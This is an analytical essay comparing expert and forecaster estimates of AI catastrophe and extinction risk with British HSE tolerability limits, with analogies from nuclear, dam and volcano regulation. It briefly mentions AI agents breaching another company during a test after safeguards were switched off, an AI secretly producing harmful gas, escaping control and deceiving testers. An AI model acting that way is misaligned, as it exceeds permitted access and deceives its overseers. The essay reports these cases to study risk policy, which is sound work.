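| 2100 | 1 in 21,000 | ALARP region | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |

The two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of the limit for every deadline. For 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% works out to about half the limit and the experts' 3% to almost four times the limit. Citations of the tournament can easily omit this difference. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that its forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but don't mention that the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

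The gap was even wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project with people chosen because they disagreed. If every existential catastrophe meant extinction, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 would give an annual extinction risk of 1 in 65,000, and the concerned group's 20% would give 1 in 350.

The method used to pool the same experts' answers can change whether a risk is judged acceptable. Suppose the five imaginary experts whose answers ran from 0.01% to 30% were estimating the chance of extinction over 75 years. Their mean of 7.2% would give an individual risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Their median of 1% would give 1 in 7,500, which is also unacceptable. The geometric mean of their odds, equivalent to a probability of 0.74%, would give about 1 in 10,100, just inside the ALARP region.

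The last two results are so close that a regulator shouldn't treat them differently. A small change in one expert's answer would move either result across the limit. The mean is ten times the limit, but most of it comes from one expert's answer of 30%. A regulator would want to know the reason for that answer before relying on the mean.

### A dangerous decade

Whether AI risk exceeds the limit can depend on the period over which it is averaged, even when humanity's overall chance of survival is the same. Suppose AI poses a 0.5% risk of extinction, all of it within one decade. The average annual risk is 1 in 2,000 over that decade, five times the limit, but 1 in 20,000 over a century, half the limit.

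*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stricter limits for shorter periods, because a shorter period contains a smaller share of the overall risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year corresponds to about 0.1% per decade and 1% per century. The 0.5% risk is above the limit for a decade but below the limit for a century.

The rule makes sense for a reactor, which will be about as dangerous next year as it is this year. But if the danger from AI lasts only one decade, that decade contains all the risk, so the reason for a stricter limit no longer applies. Very short periods also miss slow harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle, but notes that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period.

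Averaging over a century understates the annual risk for most people alive today, because few of them will live through all of it. Someone with 40 years left to live faces the whole 0.5%, and only 30 of those years are safe. Their average risk is 1 in 8,000 a year, which is above the limit. For someone with 60 years left, it is 1 in 12,000.

British practice mostly supports judging the dangerous decade by itself. HSE requires a guard on a dangerous machine however briefly the machine is used, and does not let an employer offset a dangerous month against a safe year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors, in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that operators should assess the whole period of a project and not just part of it. But ONR also accepts temporary increases in risk for essential work, such as maintenance or decommissioning, if the operator monitors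 and controls them.

ONR's examples of temporary increases in risk give only weak support to an AI developer who argues that the next decade is a similar increase on the way to a safer world. Those examples are mostly about dealing with dangers that already exist, such as an ageing plant. The developer would be creating the danger, and would also have to show that it will end.

LEAP's experts don't seem to expect the danger to end soon. Their medians for rapid progress imply an annual risk of about 0.22% until 2030, 0.21% from then until 2050, and 0.11% in the second half of the century. If they expected only one dangerous decade, the risk would fall almost to zero after it. Medians for different deadlines may come from different people, so this is only a rough reading. The tournament's superforecasters expected the danger to come later. Their medians imply that the annual risk of extinction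 rises from 1 in 8 million before 2030 to about 1 in 14,000 after 2050.

### The limit on disasters

HSE's disaster criterion allows an industrial site at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. A regulator willing to treat the AI industry as one site could apply this criterion without extending it, because it already covers a catastrophe that kills 800 million people.

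Under rapid progress, LEAP's rates are 7 to 11 times the criterion. Under slow progress, the rate is slightly below the criterion for 2030, twice it for 2050 and 1.4 times it for 2100. This is a very lenient test, because 800 million deaths count the same as 50. It also leaves out smaller AI accidents that would kill at least 50 people, which the criterion includes.

A stricter test extends the criterion to larger death tolls along an F-N line. HSE was open to extending it and referred readers to techniques for doing so. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document about major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, inspectors assumed a slope of −1. The line is then F = 0.01 / N, and for 800 million deaths the limit is

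0.01 / 800,000,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

That is once in 80 billion years, nearly six times the age of the universe. LEAP's lowest rate, for slow progress by 2030, is 14 million times higher than that. The lowest estimate of all, the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% by 2030, is 980,000 times higher than the same once-in-80-billion-years rate.

The AI estimates also exceed other published limits. The British line for transporting dangerous goods starts from 500 deaths and is ten times more lenient. The Dutch line, which has a slope of −2, would permit the death of 800 million people about once in 600 billion billion years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that acceptable frequencies for an accident with only 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

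### Can the line be extended this far?

There are good reasons to distrust factors in the millions, even though they look decisive. HSE compared the risk of industrial accidents with that of natural disasters, but natural disasters would also exceed the extended limit. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If such an impact happens once in that length of time and would kill at least a tenth of humanity, its frequency is about 1,200 times the extended limit.

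The extended line also contradicts HSE's own limits on individual risk. A hazard with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone would be on the boundary of the broadly acceptable region for individual risk, but it would be 800,000 times more likely than the extended line allows.

The contradiction arises because the line is meant for a single site. A chemical plant endangers some thousands of neighbours, and a country has many such plants, each with its own allowance. AI could endanger everyone at once, so holding the whole industry to the allowance for one plant is very strict. Suppose the world had 100,000 major industrial sites (an invented number) and AI received their combined allowance. The limit for 800 million deaths would then be about 1 in 800,000 a year. LEAP's lowest rate would still be about 140 times the limit, and the superforecasters' lowest about 10 times.

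The AI estimates exceed the limit even after a very generous correction, but the size of the excess depends on the correction. A claim that AI exceeds the limit "by a factor of millions" would mostly reflect how far someone had extrapolated a rule for chemical works.

The rule is also less strict in practice than the word "intolerable" suggests. The withdrawn guidance calls this region "uncomfortably high", and inspectors did not force sites to reduce a risk that was excessive only by the societal measure. In the short term, they looked for voluntary measures at low or reasonable cost. HSE said that it had adopted no other criterion for societal risk, so Britain has no official limit for the risk of an event that kills a million people or everyone.

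### What a limit for extinction would have to count

On a line with a slope of −1, extinction counts as exactly ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, because ten times as many people die. This ratio doesn't account for the survivors' ability to rebuild and change the rules after the smaller catastrophe. Industrial limits partly rely on this kind of learning, since regulators revise them after accidents.

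A limit for extinction would also have to include people who are not yet born. ONR expects operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, while HSE says there is no generally agreed weight for irreversible harm to them. About 130 million babies are born each year, so adding the next century's births would raise N from 8 billion to about 21 billion and make the limit 2.6 times stricter. Including births over a much longer period could make it thousands of times stricter, and at some point it would amount to a ban.

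AI's benefits, however, are a reason for a higher limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators should always consider benefits when they set a limit, even if nobody may later cite those benefits to justify exceeding it. If AI could prevent a large share of deaths from disease, people might reasonably accept a higher risk from it than from a chemical works. It is less clear that they could accept that risk on behalf of people who would rather go without AI.

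British ministers could judge the risk at Canvey Island barely tolerable because they answered to a parliament that represented the people living there. No institution represents everyone an AI catastrophe would kill, so even a well-reasoned limit on AI risk would lack the authority of HSE's figure.

### Would nuclear or aviation regulators call it intolerable?

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech and co-wrote the Delphi study, made the best-known version of this comparison. In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), he said of the panel's 10% probabilities that "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable" in nuclear power or aviation. The heading above his comment called the risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

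Thompson's claim doesn't follow if the measure is individual risk. A 10% probability over five years is 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe kills a million of the world's 8 billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 380,000 a year. That is in the ALARP region and below the 1 in 100,000 that HSE adopted as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. Even at the panel's highest figure, 21.5%, the risk is 1 in 165,000. For a 10% probability to exceed the general limit of 1 in 10,000, the average catastrophe would have to kill about 38 million people.

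The societal measure supports Thompson much better. If AI counts as one site, 2.1% a year is 105 times the limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, but this compares a whole industry with a single site. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors just met HSE's criterion, the chance of at least one such accident somewhere would be about 8% a year, well above 2.1%. Thompson's claim therefore depends on the limit being stricter for a million deaths than for 50. If the limit follows the line with a slope of −1, all the reactors together could have a million-death accident only about once in 230,000 years. The AI risk is 4,800 times that rate, and nuclear regulators would surely call it intolerable.

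Aviation is a less useful comparison, because its limit applies to accidents that kill a few hundred people at most. If each of 25,000 airliners just met the standard, with a 1 in 3,300 chance of disaster a year, the expected total would be seven or eight disasters a year. Aviation rules set no limit for an accident that kills a million people, because no airliner could cause one.

These comparisons assume that the catastrophe kills people. But panellists in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) could also count $100 billion in losses or a "global collapse of democracy and civil rights". HSE's numerical limits don't cover either. The nuclear industry's record on financial losses complicates Thompson's argument. Official estimates put the cost of both Chernobyl and Fukushima above $100 billion. Two such accidents in about 70 years of commercial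 nuclear power works out to nearly 3% a year, slightly more than the 2.1% for AI. Governments tightened their rules after both accidents and some closed their reactors, but most kept them running.

So Thompson is right if a reasonable share of the panel's 10% estimate refers to mass death, but we can't tell how large that share is from the published averages. If the experts were mostly thinking of financial losses, the nuclear comparison doesn't show that the risk is intolerable.

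### The verdicts side by side

In this table, the first verdict assumes that the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, or a million people in the Delphi row. The second assumes extinction. For LEAP, this means assuming that every catastrophe kills everyone, while the tournament's figures come from its separate question on extinction. The last two columns give the rate as a multiple of HSE's disaster criterion, first as written and then extended along a slope of −1 to 800 million deaths (1 million for the Delphi row). Both columns treat all of AI as one site.

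| Estimate | Individual risk | Individual risk, extinction | 50-death criterion | Extended criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, slow, by 2030 | ALARP region | Unacceptable | 0.9 times | 14 million times |
| LEAP, slow, by 2100 | ALARP region | Unacceptable | 1.4 times | 22 million times |
| LEAP, rapid, by 2030 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 11 times | 180 million times |
| LEAP, rapid, by 2100 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 7 times | 110 million times |
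| Tournament superforecasters, by 2030 | ALARP region | Broadly acceptable | 0.06 times | 980,000 times |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | ALARP region | ALARP region | 1.4 times | 22 million times |
| Tournament AI experts, by 2030 | ALARP region | ALARP region | 2 times | 34 million times |
| Tournament AI experts, by 2100 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 8 times | 130 million times |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | ALARP region | Not asked | 240 times | 4.8 million times |

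The Delphi panel has the highest annual rate in the table, but its individual risk is in the ALARP region because a million deaths is a small fraction of humanity. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is the only one in the "broadly acceptable" region, and a British regulator would not ignore even that risk. In the late 1990s, the public's risk of dying in a gas accident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is also broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks were putting their tenants in danger.

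Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, and recommend a margin of safety. In one comparable situation, HSE already uses a limit ten times stricter than its general one. It advises against most new housing near a hazardous chemical plant if the individual risk there is above 1 in 100,000 a year. It can be stricter in this case because refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing site safer.

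The same reasoning could apply to AI systems that nobody has built yet, although society might lose far more by forgoing them than by forgoing some houses. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, most of the individual risks in the ALARP region would become unacceptable. The exceptions would be the Delphi figure, if no more than about 1.7 million people die, and the 2030 estimates from the superforecasters, who gave their final answers a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

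## Whether the elicited probabilities are reliable enough for the comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on experts' probabilities of human extinction from AI. The two Princeton computer scientists think that forecasts of this event are guesses that people trust too much because they look like measurements. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its LEAP panel. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. If they are right, the comparison with engineering limits fails whichever panel or time horizon is chosen.

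### The case against the numbers

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes take the place of a missing record. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact cause a global famine, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls with size. Physicists can calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. Researchers have no similar theory relating observations of today's AI systems to the probability of extinction.

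That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't validate for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event on a long list. One reports it exactly. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and their scores barely differ. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the Brier score, and about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

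Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for ordinary forecasting contests, but they go too far when they call the error undetectable. About 300 forecasts would be enough to detect it if they all concerned very rare events. However, it is hard to find 300 such events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to be informative.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to err on the high side, partly because of self-selection, which they think affects forecasters as well as AI researchers. Scoring may push estimates up too. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between 0.01% and 1% does better near the top of the range. Agreement among forecasters would not be reassuring either, because some tournaments pay people to predict each other's answers. Once the organisers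 have published a median, the easiest strategy next time is to start from it, so estimates would converge even if nobody had learned anything.

Some people who give these estimates agree with the criticism. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine generally optimistic about technology, disputes the steps by which present AI systems would lead to disaster. It notes that the alarming incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face, all happened while developers were training or testing models, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards in the Hugging Face case. The essay also criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND excluded nuclear war because there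 are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but it thought AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to do so. The essay questions why an AI that could commandeer factories to make gas couldn't use them to make warheads.

This is a good argument against precise estimates of extinction, but a weaker one against estimates for a million deaths. The essay accepts that AI could help people start a nuclear war or use a biological weapon, and treats a war that kills hundreds of millions as reason enough to act. The incidents occurred in tests, but that is only partly reassuring, since the Hugging Face agents broke into another company from inside a test.

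### What follows from refusing a number

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that without probabilities for one-off events, experts would have to use words like "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%. He also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply much knowledge, since we would give a 50% chance of heads to both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but object that nobody has justified these particular estimates of AI risk. Alexander's defence therefore shows that experts may state probabilities, but not that a government should rely on them.

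The blog worldspiritsockpuppet observes that investors rely on such guesses all the time. A company can't go bankrupt often enough to give a frequency, yet its share price reflects the chance that it will. Two differences weaken the analogy. Traders lose money when they are wrong, as a commenter there notes, and most people who estimate the risk from AI don't. Thousands of companies also fail every year, so a trader who misjudges bankruptcies will eventually find out.

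A regulator that declines to state a probability still has to act as if it had some value. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, and the safeguard is worth its cost when the yearly chance is above 0.2%. A regulator that rejects the safeguard is therefore acting as if the chance is lower than that.

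Narayanan and Kapoor respond by recommending policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better security at AI companies, but it doesn't help with expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is high. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, where it first appeared, Aryeh Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. He added that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own judgement about the likelihood of extinction when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk.

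The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must justify the numbers. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must show that its reactor is safe enough, and it doesn't get a licence if its figures are unreliable. The lack of a reliable estimate would therefore block a reactor but not an AI model. Whether to treat a new model more like a reactor or more like a book is a political choice that evidence about forecasters can't settle.

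### How accurate the forecasters have been

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament with what had happened since. Both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

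Across all the short-term questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should prefer the superforecasters' estimates if they give any weight to these estimates at all. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and the probability they gave to extinction, so a regulator can't use that accuracy to choose between the higher and lower estimates.

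Underestimating AI progress is a reason to raise the estimated risk, but only by a limited amount. LEAP's median risk estimates for 2050 were 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If these were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the overall estimate from 1.8% to 3.4%. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%. People disagree far more about what powerful AI would do. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 still differed more than a hundredfold at the end, and no short-term question has tested which side is closer to the truth.

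Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI. These harms range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller harms, and Harford thinks this may help us judge the forecasts of larger ones. The forecast chance of the largest harm is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

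Others doubt that small harms help much in estimating catastrophic risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, not the ones people fear. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the same point about laboratory findings. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospital data into models and compared the results with actual deaths, but no model derives a probability of extinction from evidence that an AI system deceives its testers.

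These objections weaken the evidence from a good forecasting record, but a bad record would still be informative. If forecasters put the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills a thousand people at 1%, and two such accidents happen within five years, nobody should trust their estimate for an accident that kills a million.

### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

American regulators have already had to compare experts' probabilities with a fixed limit. The US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, near several small extinct volcanoes. Molten rock rising through a crack could form a sheet, called a dike, that cuts through the tunnels. Federal rules let the planners leave an event out of their safety analysis if it had less than one chance in 10,000 of happening within 10,000 years, which is 10 in a billion per year.

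In 1996 a panel of ten volcano experts estimated the chance of a dike hitting the repository. They could draw on about 15 years of research at the site, according to *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. The Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* describes their method, which starts by dividing the number of past eruptions by the time in which they happened. If a region had five eruptions in the last million years, for example, and one eruption in 300 would send a dike through the repository, the rate of hits would be 17 in a billion per year.

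Each expert then decided which period to count, where the volcanic zone ended, how long dikes could be and how many old volcanoes might be buried under sediment. Where they were unsure, they weighted the alternatives. Analysts calculated the result for every combination, so each expert had a distribution instead of a single number. The table shows five of the ten distributions from the *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis*, in hits per billion years.

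| Expert | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 0.09 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Alexander McBirney | 0.7 | 4.3 | 18 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.3 | 9.9 | 31 |
| Bruce Crowe | 0.7 | 11 | 35 |
| George Thompson | 7.2 | 33 | 74 |

Duffield's mean is far below the limit of 10 in a billion a year, and Thompson's is more than three times the limit. Kuntz's and Crowe's means are close to each other but on opposite sides of the limit. McBirney's estimate is within the limit if the regulator uses the mean, but over it if the regulator uses the 95th percentile. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* reports a mean for the whole panel of about 17 in a billion a year, or 1 in 60 million, which is 1.7 times the limit.

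This result meant that the planners had to work out how much radiation an eruption would release and include it, weighted by its probability, in the dose they compared with a separate limit. It did not make the repository unacceptable. The panel's numbers therefore only had to be good enough to show whether the hazard needed further analysis, which requires much less accuracy than deciding whether to forbid something.

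An aerial survey in 1999 detected magnetic signals that might come from more buried volcanoes. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues explain in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data* that these could raise the hazard as much as tenfold, and that the project was drilling to find out. The updated elicitation of 2008 gave a wider range, from about 0.6 to 100 in a billion, with a slightly higher mean than in 1996 and a slightly lower median. These small changes in the mean and median suggest that the method gives consistent answers, but they are weaker evidence of its accuracy, because no eruption has tested either estimate.

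In 2004 a federal court rejected the 10,000-year period because the National Academy of Sciences had advised the government to cover the time of greatest risk, which could come much later. The Environmental Protection Agency then extended the period to a million years but kept the cut-off for rare events at the same yearly rate. If the agency had allowed one chance in 10,000 over the whole million years, the cut-off would have been 100 times stricter, and even Duffield's mean would have exceeded it.

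### Cracks in dams

American dam engineers routinely compare probabilities estimated by judgment with a limit. No formula gives the chance that water will erode a hidden path through an old earth dam, so a team at the Bureau of Reclamation breaks the failure into steps and estimates the probability of each. The bureau has long used a scale on which "unlikely" means 10% and "very unlikely" means 1%.

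Suppose the team thinks it unlikely (0.1) that a dam has a flaw, and very unlikely (0.01) that erosion would start there in a given year. It gives an even chance (0.5) that the dam's filter would fail to stop the erosion, and thinks it unlikely (0.1) that nobody would notice in time. Multiplying these gives a yearly probability of failure of 1 in 20,000. If the flood would kill 200 people, the average is 0.01 deaths a year, ten times the bureau's guideline.

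The team plots this estimate and its uncertainty on a graph of failure probability against deaths, where the guideline is a line. If the team had called the flaw "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely", the dam would be exactly on the line. The estimate is as fragile as any AI estimate near a limit, but dam engineers can check it by drilling into the dam and measuring how much water seeps through. They also know that large dams have failed at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, so a team whose estimate was a thousand times higher would have to explain why. When an estimate is close to the line, the bureau can pay for more investigation before it decides on repairs.

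### What AI panels lack

The volcano experts had a physical record going back millions of years that anyone could re-examine. Geologists found no dikes in the rock where the tunnels would go, and one team argued that this ruled out a rate above about 200 in a billion per year. AI experts have no record that could rule out an estimate in this way.

The volcano experts also shared a model, so analysts could trace each answer to its assumptions. For most experts, the largest source of uncertainty was the eruption rate, because there were so few eruptions to count, but about half of McBirney's uncertainty was about where future volcanoes would appear. When Narayanan and Kapoor read forecasters' reasons in the 2022 tournament, they found no comparable models, especially for what would happen once AI became powerful.

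Unlike a forecast of a volcanic eruption, a frightening forecast about AI might change the outcome by leading to laws that prevent the disaster. An AI panel therefore has to predict how governments and companies will respond as well as how the technology will behave.

Expert panels on AI risk could copy the method even without the record. They could agree on the steps that lead to a catastrophe, publish a probability for each step, and state in advance what evidence would change it. This would show where the experts disagree, though the numbers for the later steps would still be guesses.

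### Atom bombs and particle colliders

In 1942, some physicists working on the atom bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether nuclear reactions in the air could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they could not. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same discipline for AI. However, Bethe's group had a known physical process to calculate, and nobody has an equivalent for an AI system escaping control.

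The best-known numerical limit on the risk of human extinction may be a misunderstanding. Arthur Compton, who led the project's work on plutonium, supposedly would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a magazine interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 17 years after the events. In his own 1956 memoir, Compton describes the same alarm but doesn't give the figure. He writes that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly established that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, since the calculation showed that ignition was impossible.

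The debate over a particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, is better documented. Before it opened in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. They had theoretical reasons to think it couldn't. Some also argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the stars, and calculated from this that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 50 million.

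In a 2004 paper, the physicist Adrian Kent questioned whether that bound was low enough. With 6 billion people then alive, it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill that many people. Kent estimated that to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a million billion a year. He also wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it.

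The lowest AI estimate, the superforecasters' 1 in 8 million a year for extinction by 2030, is more than a hundred million times Kent's limit. It's also weaker evidence of the risk than the collider figure, which was an upper bound because evidence from space ruled out anything higher. There is no such evidence for AI, so an AI panel can only give a best guess, and the true risk may be higher.

### When the argument itself is wrong

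Even an upper bound depends on the reasoning behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in a 2010 paper. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second term is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

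Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that one in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious mistake, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001, or about one in a million, which is about 1,000 times the calculated risk. Almost all of the total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation would barely reduce it.

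Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo, assumed that the more common form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

Allowing for mistakes raises low estimates of AI risk proportionally far more than it reduces high ones. Suppose a sceptic's reasoning gives a 0.01% risk, but the sceptic admits a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and would put the risk at 5% in that case. The sceptic's overall estimate should be about 0.5%, fifty times higher. A pessimist who starts from 50% and also allows a 10% chance that the risk is really 5% only comes down to 45.5%. This is a reason to be especially suspicious of very low figures, including any developer's claim that its model has a one in a billion chance of causing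 a catastrophe.

The formula does not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, though. They point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the 10% and the 5% are guesses too.

### Which number to hold against the limit

When a probability is this uncertain, the regulator has to decide which part of the distribution to compare with the limit. Suppose an analyst's median estimate of a yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000, but the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower, so the 90% range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. If the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve when plotted in powers of ten), then

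mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ, the width of the curve, is ln(100) / 1.645, or about 2.8, so the mean is about 50 times the median, which makes it 1 in 2,000. The table compares this case with one in which the true figure could be only ten times higher or lower. The limit is HSE's 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

| Measure | 100 times higher or lower | 10 times higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
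| Median | 1 in 100,000, passes | 1 in 100,000, passes |
| Mean | 1 in 2,000, fails | 1 in 38,000, passes |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000, fails | 1 in 10,000, at the limit |

In the first case, the median risk is within the limit but the mean is above it. In the second, the median is the same and the mean is also within the limit, so knowing more about a risk can be enough to bring its mean within the limit.

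For a person exposed to an uncertain risk, the mean is the probability that matters. If one mushroom in 20 is deadly and the rest are harmless, the median mushroom is safe, but someone who eats one at random has a 5% chance of dying. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because the risk is probably much lower than the mean suggests. That reason is true, but it doesn't follow that a regulator should use the median. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to judge radiation doses from Yucca Mountain in the distant future by their median, but its final rule in 2008 used the mean.

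The mean is problematic because it depends heavily on the top of the distribution, which analysts know least about. In the wider example, the top 5% contributes almost 90% of the mean.

An upper percentile is a more cautious test, and it gives developers a reason to pay for research that narrows the range. It can also change whether a risk passes. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is equivalent to 1 in 21,000 a year, which is within HSE's limit, but a quarter of them gave at least 1%, or about 1 in 7,800 a year, which exceeds it. A regulator who used the 95th percentile of a large AI panel would probably reject everything, because such panels nearly always include some people who think disaster is likely.

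The regulator could also act without choosing a single estimate. A comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends first deciding how high the probability would have to be to justify a measure, then checking where the range of estimates falls. If the whole range is above or below that threshold, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. The 2022 tournament's medians for 2050 and 2100 show that the risk isn't broadly acceptable, because both groups' medians are well above 1 in a million a year, but they don't settle whether it is unacceptable.

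In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. Two experts could both put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. One might have plenty of evidence, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. The other might assign only 0.1% to evidence for catastrophe and 0.3% to evidence against, with the remaining 99.6% assigned to ignorance. More research is unlikely to change the first expert's view but could easily change the second's. A regulator could use Lohn's method to distinguish these cases, but not to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

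The last option is to plan for the worst credible case regardless of its probability, as HSE does with poorly understood hazards. The regulator would still need a rule for what counts as credible, because otherwise it could not exclude even far-fetched scenarios. At Yucca Mountain, the cut-off applied to volcanoes was 10 in a billion a year. Even the lowest AI estimate, the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, is about 12 times that rate, so a safety analysis using the same cut-off would have to include the risk.

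## Applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" test to AI

Under the British scheme, a regulator applies ALARP only to risks below the upper limit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for its inspectors, says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's estimates put the individual risk above the limit for every deadline, so developers couldn't justify the risk by arguing that more safeguards would cost too much. They would have to reduce it or stop. If progress is slow and a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the risk is in the ALARP region, where cost can be a reason to reject a safeguard.

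Cost-effective mitigations might not bring the risk in the rapid scenario below the limit. The Delphi panel's answers imply that these mitigations would cut the annual rate of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 47%. The same cut would reduce LEAP's individual risk for 2050 from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 9,100, still slightly above the limit of 1 in 10,000.

### What the test needs

To apply ALARP, a developer needs a list of possible measures, the cost and risk reduction of each, and a gross disproportion factor. The developer may reject a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the factor.

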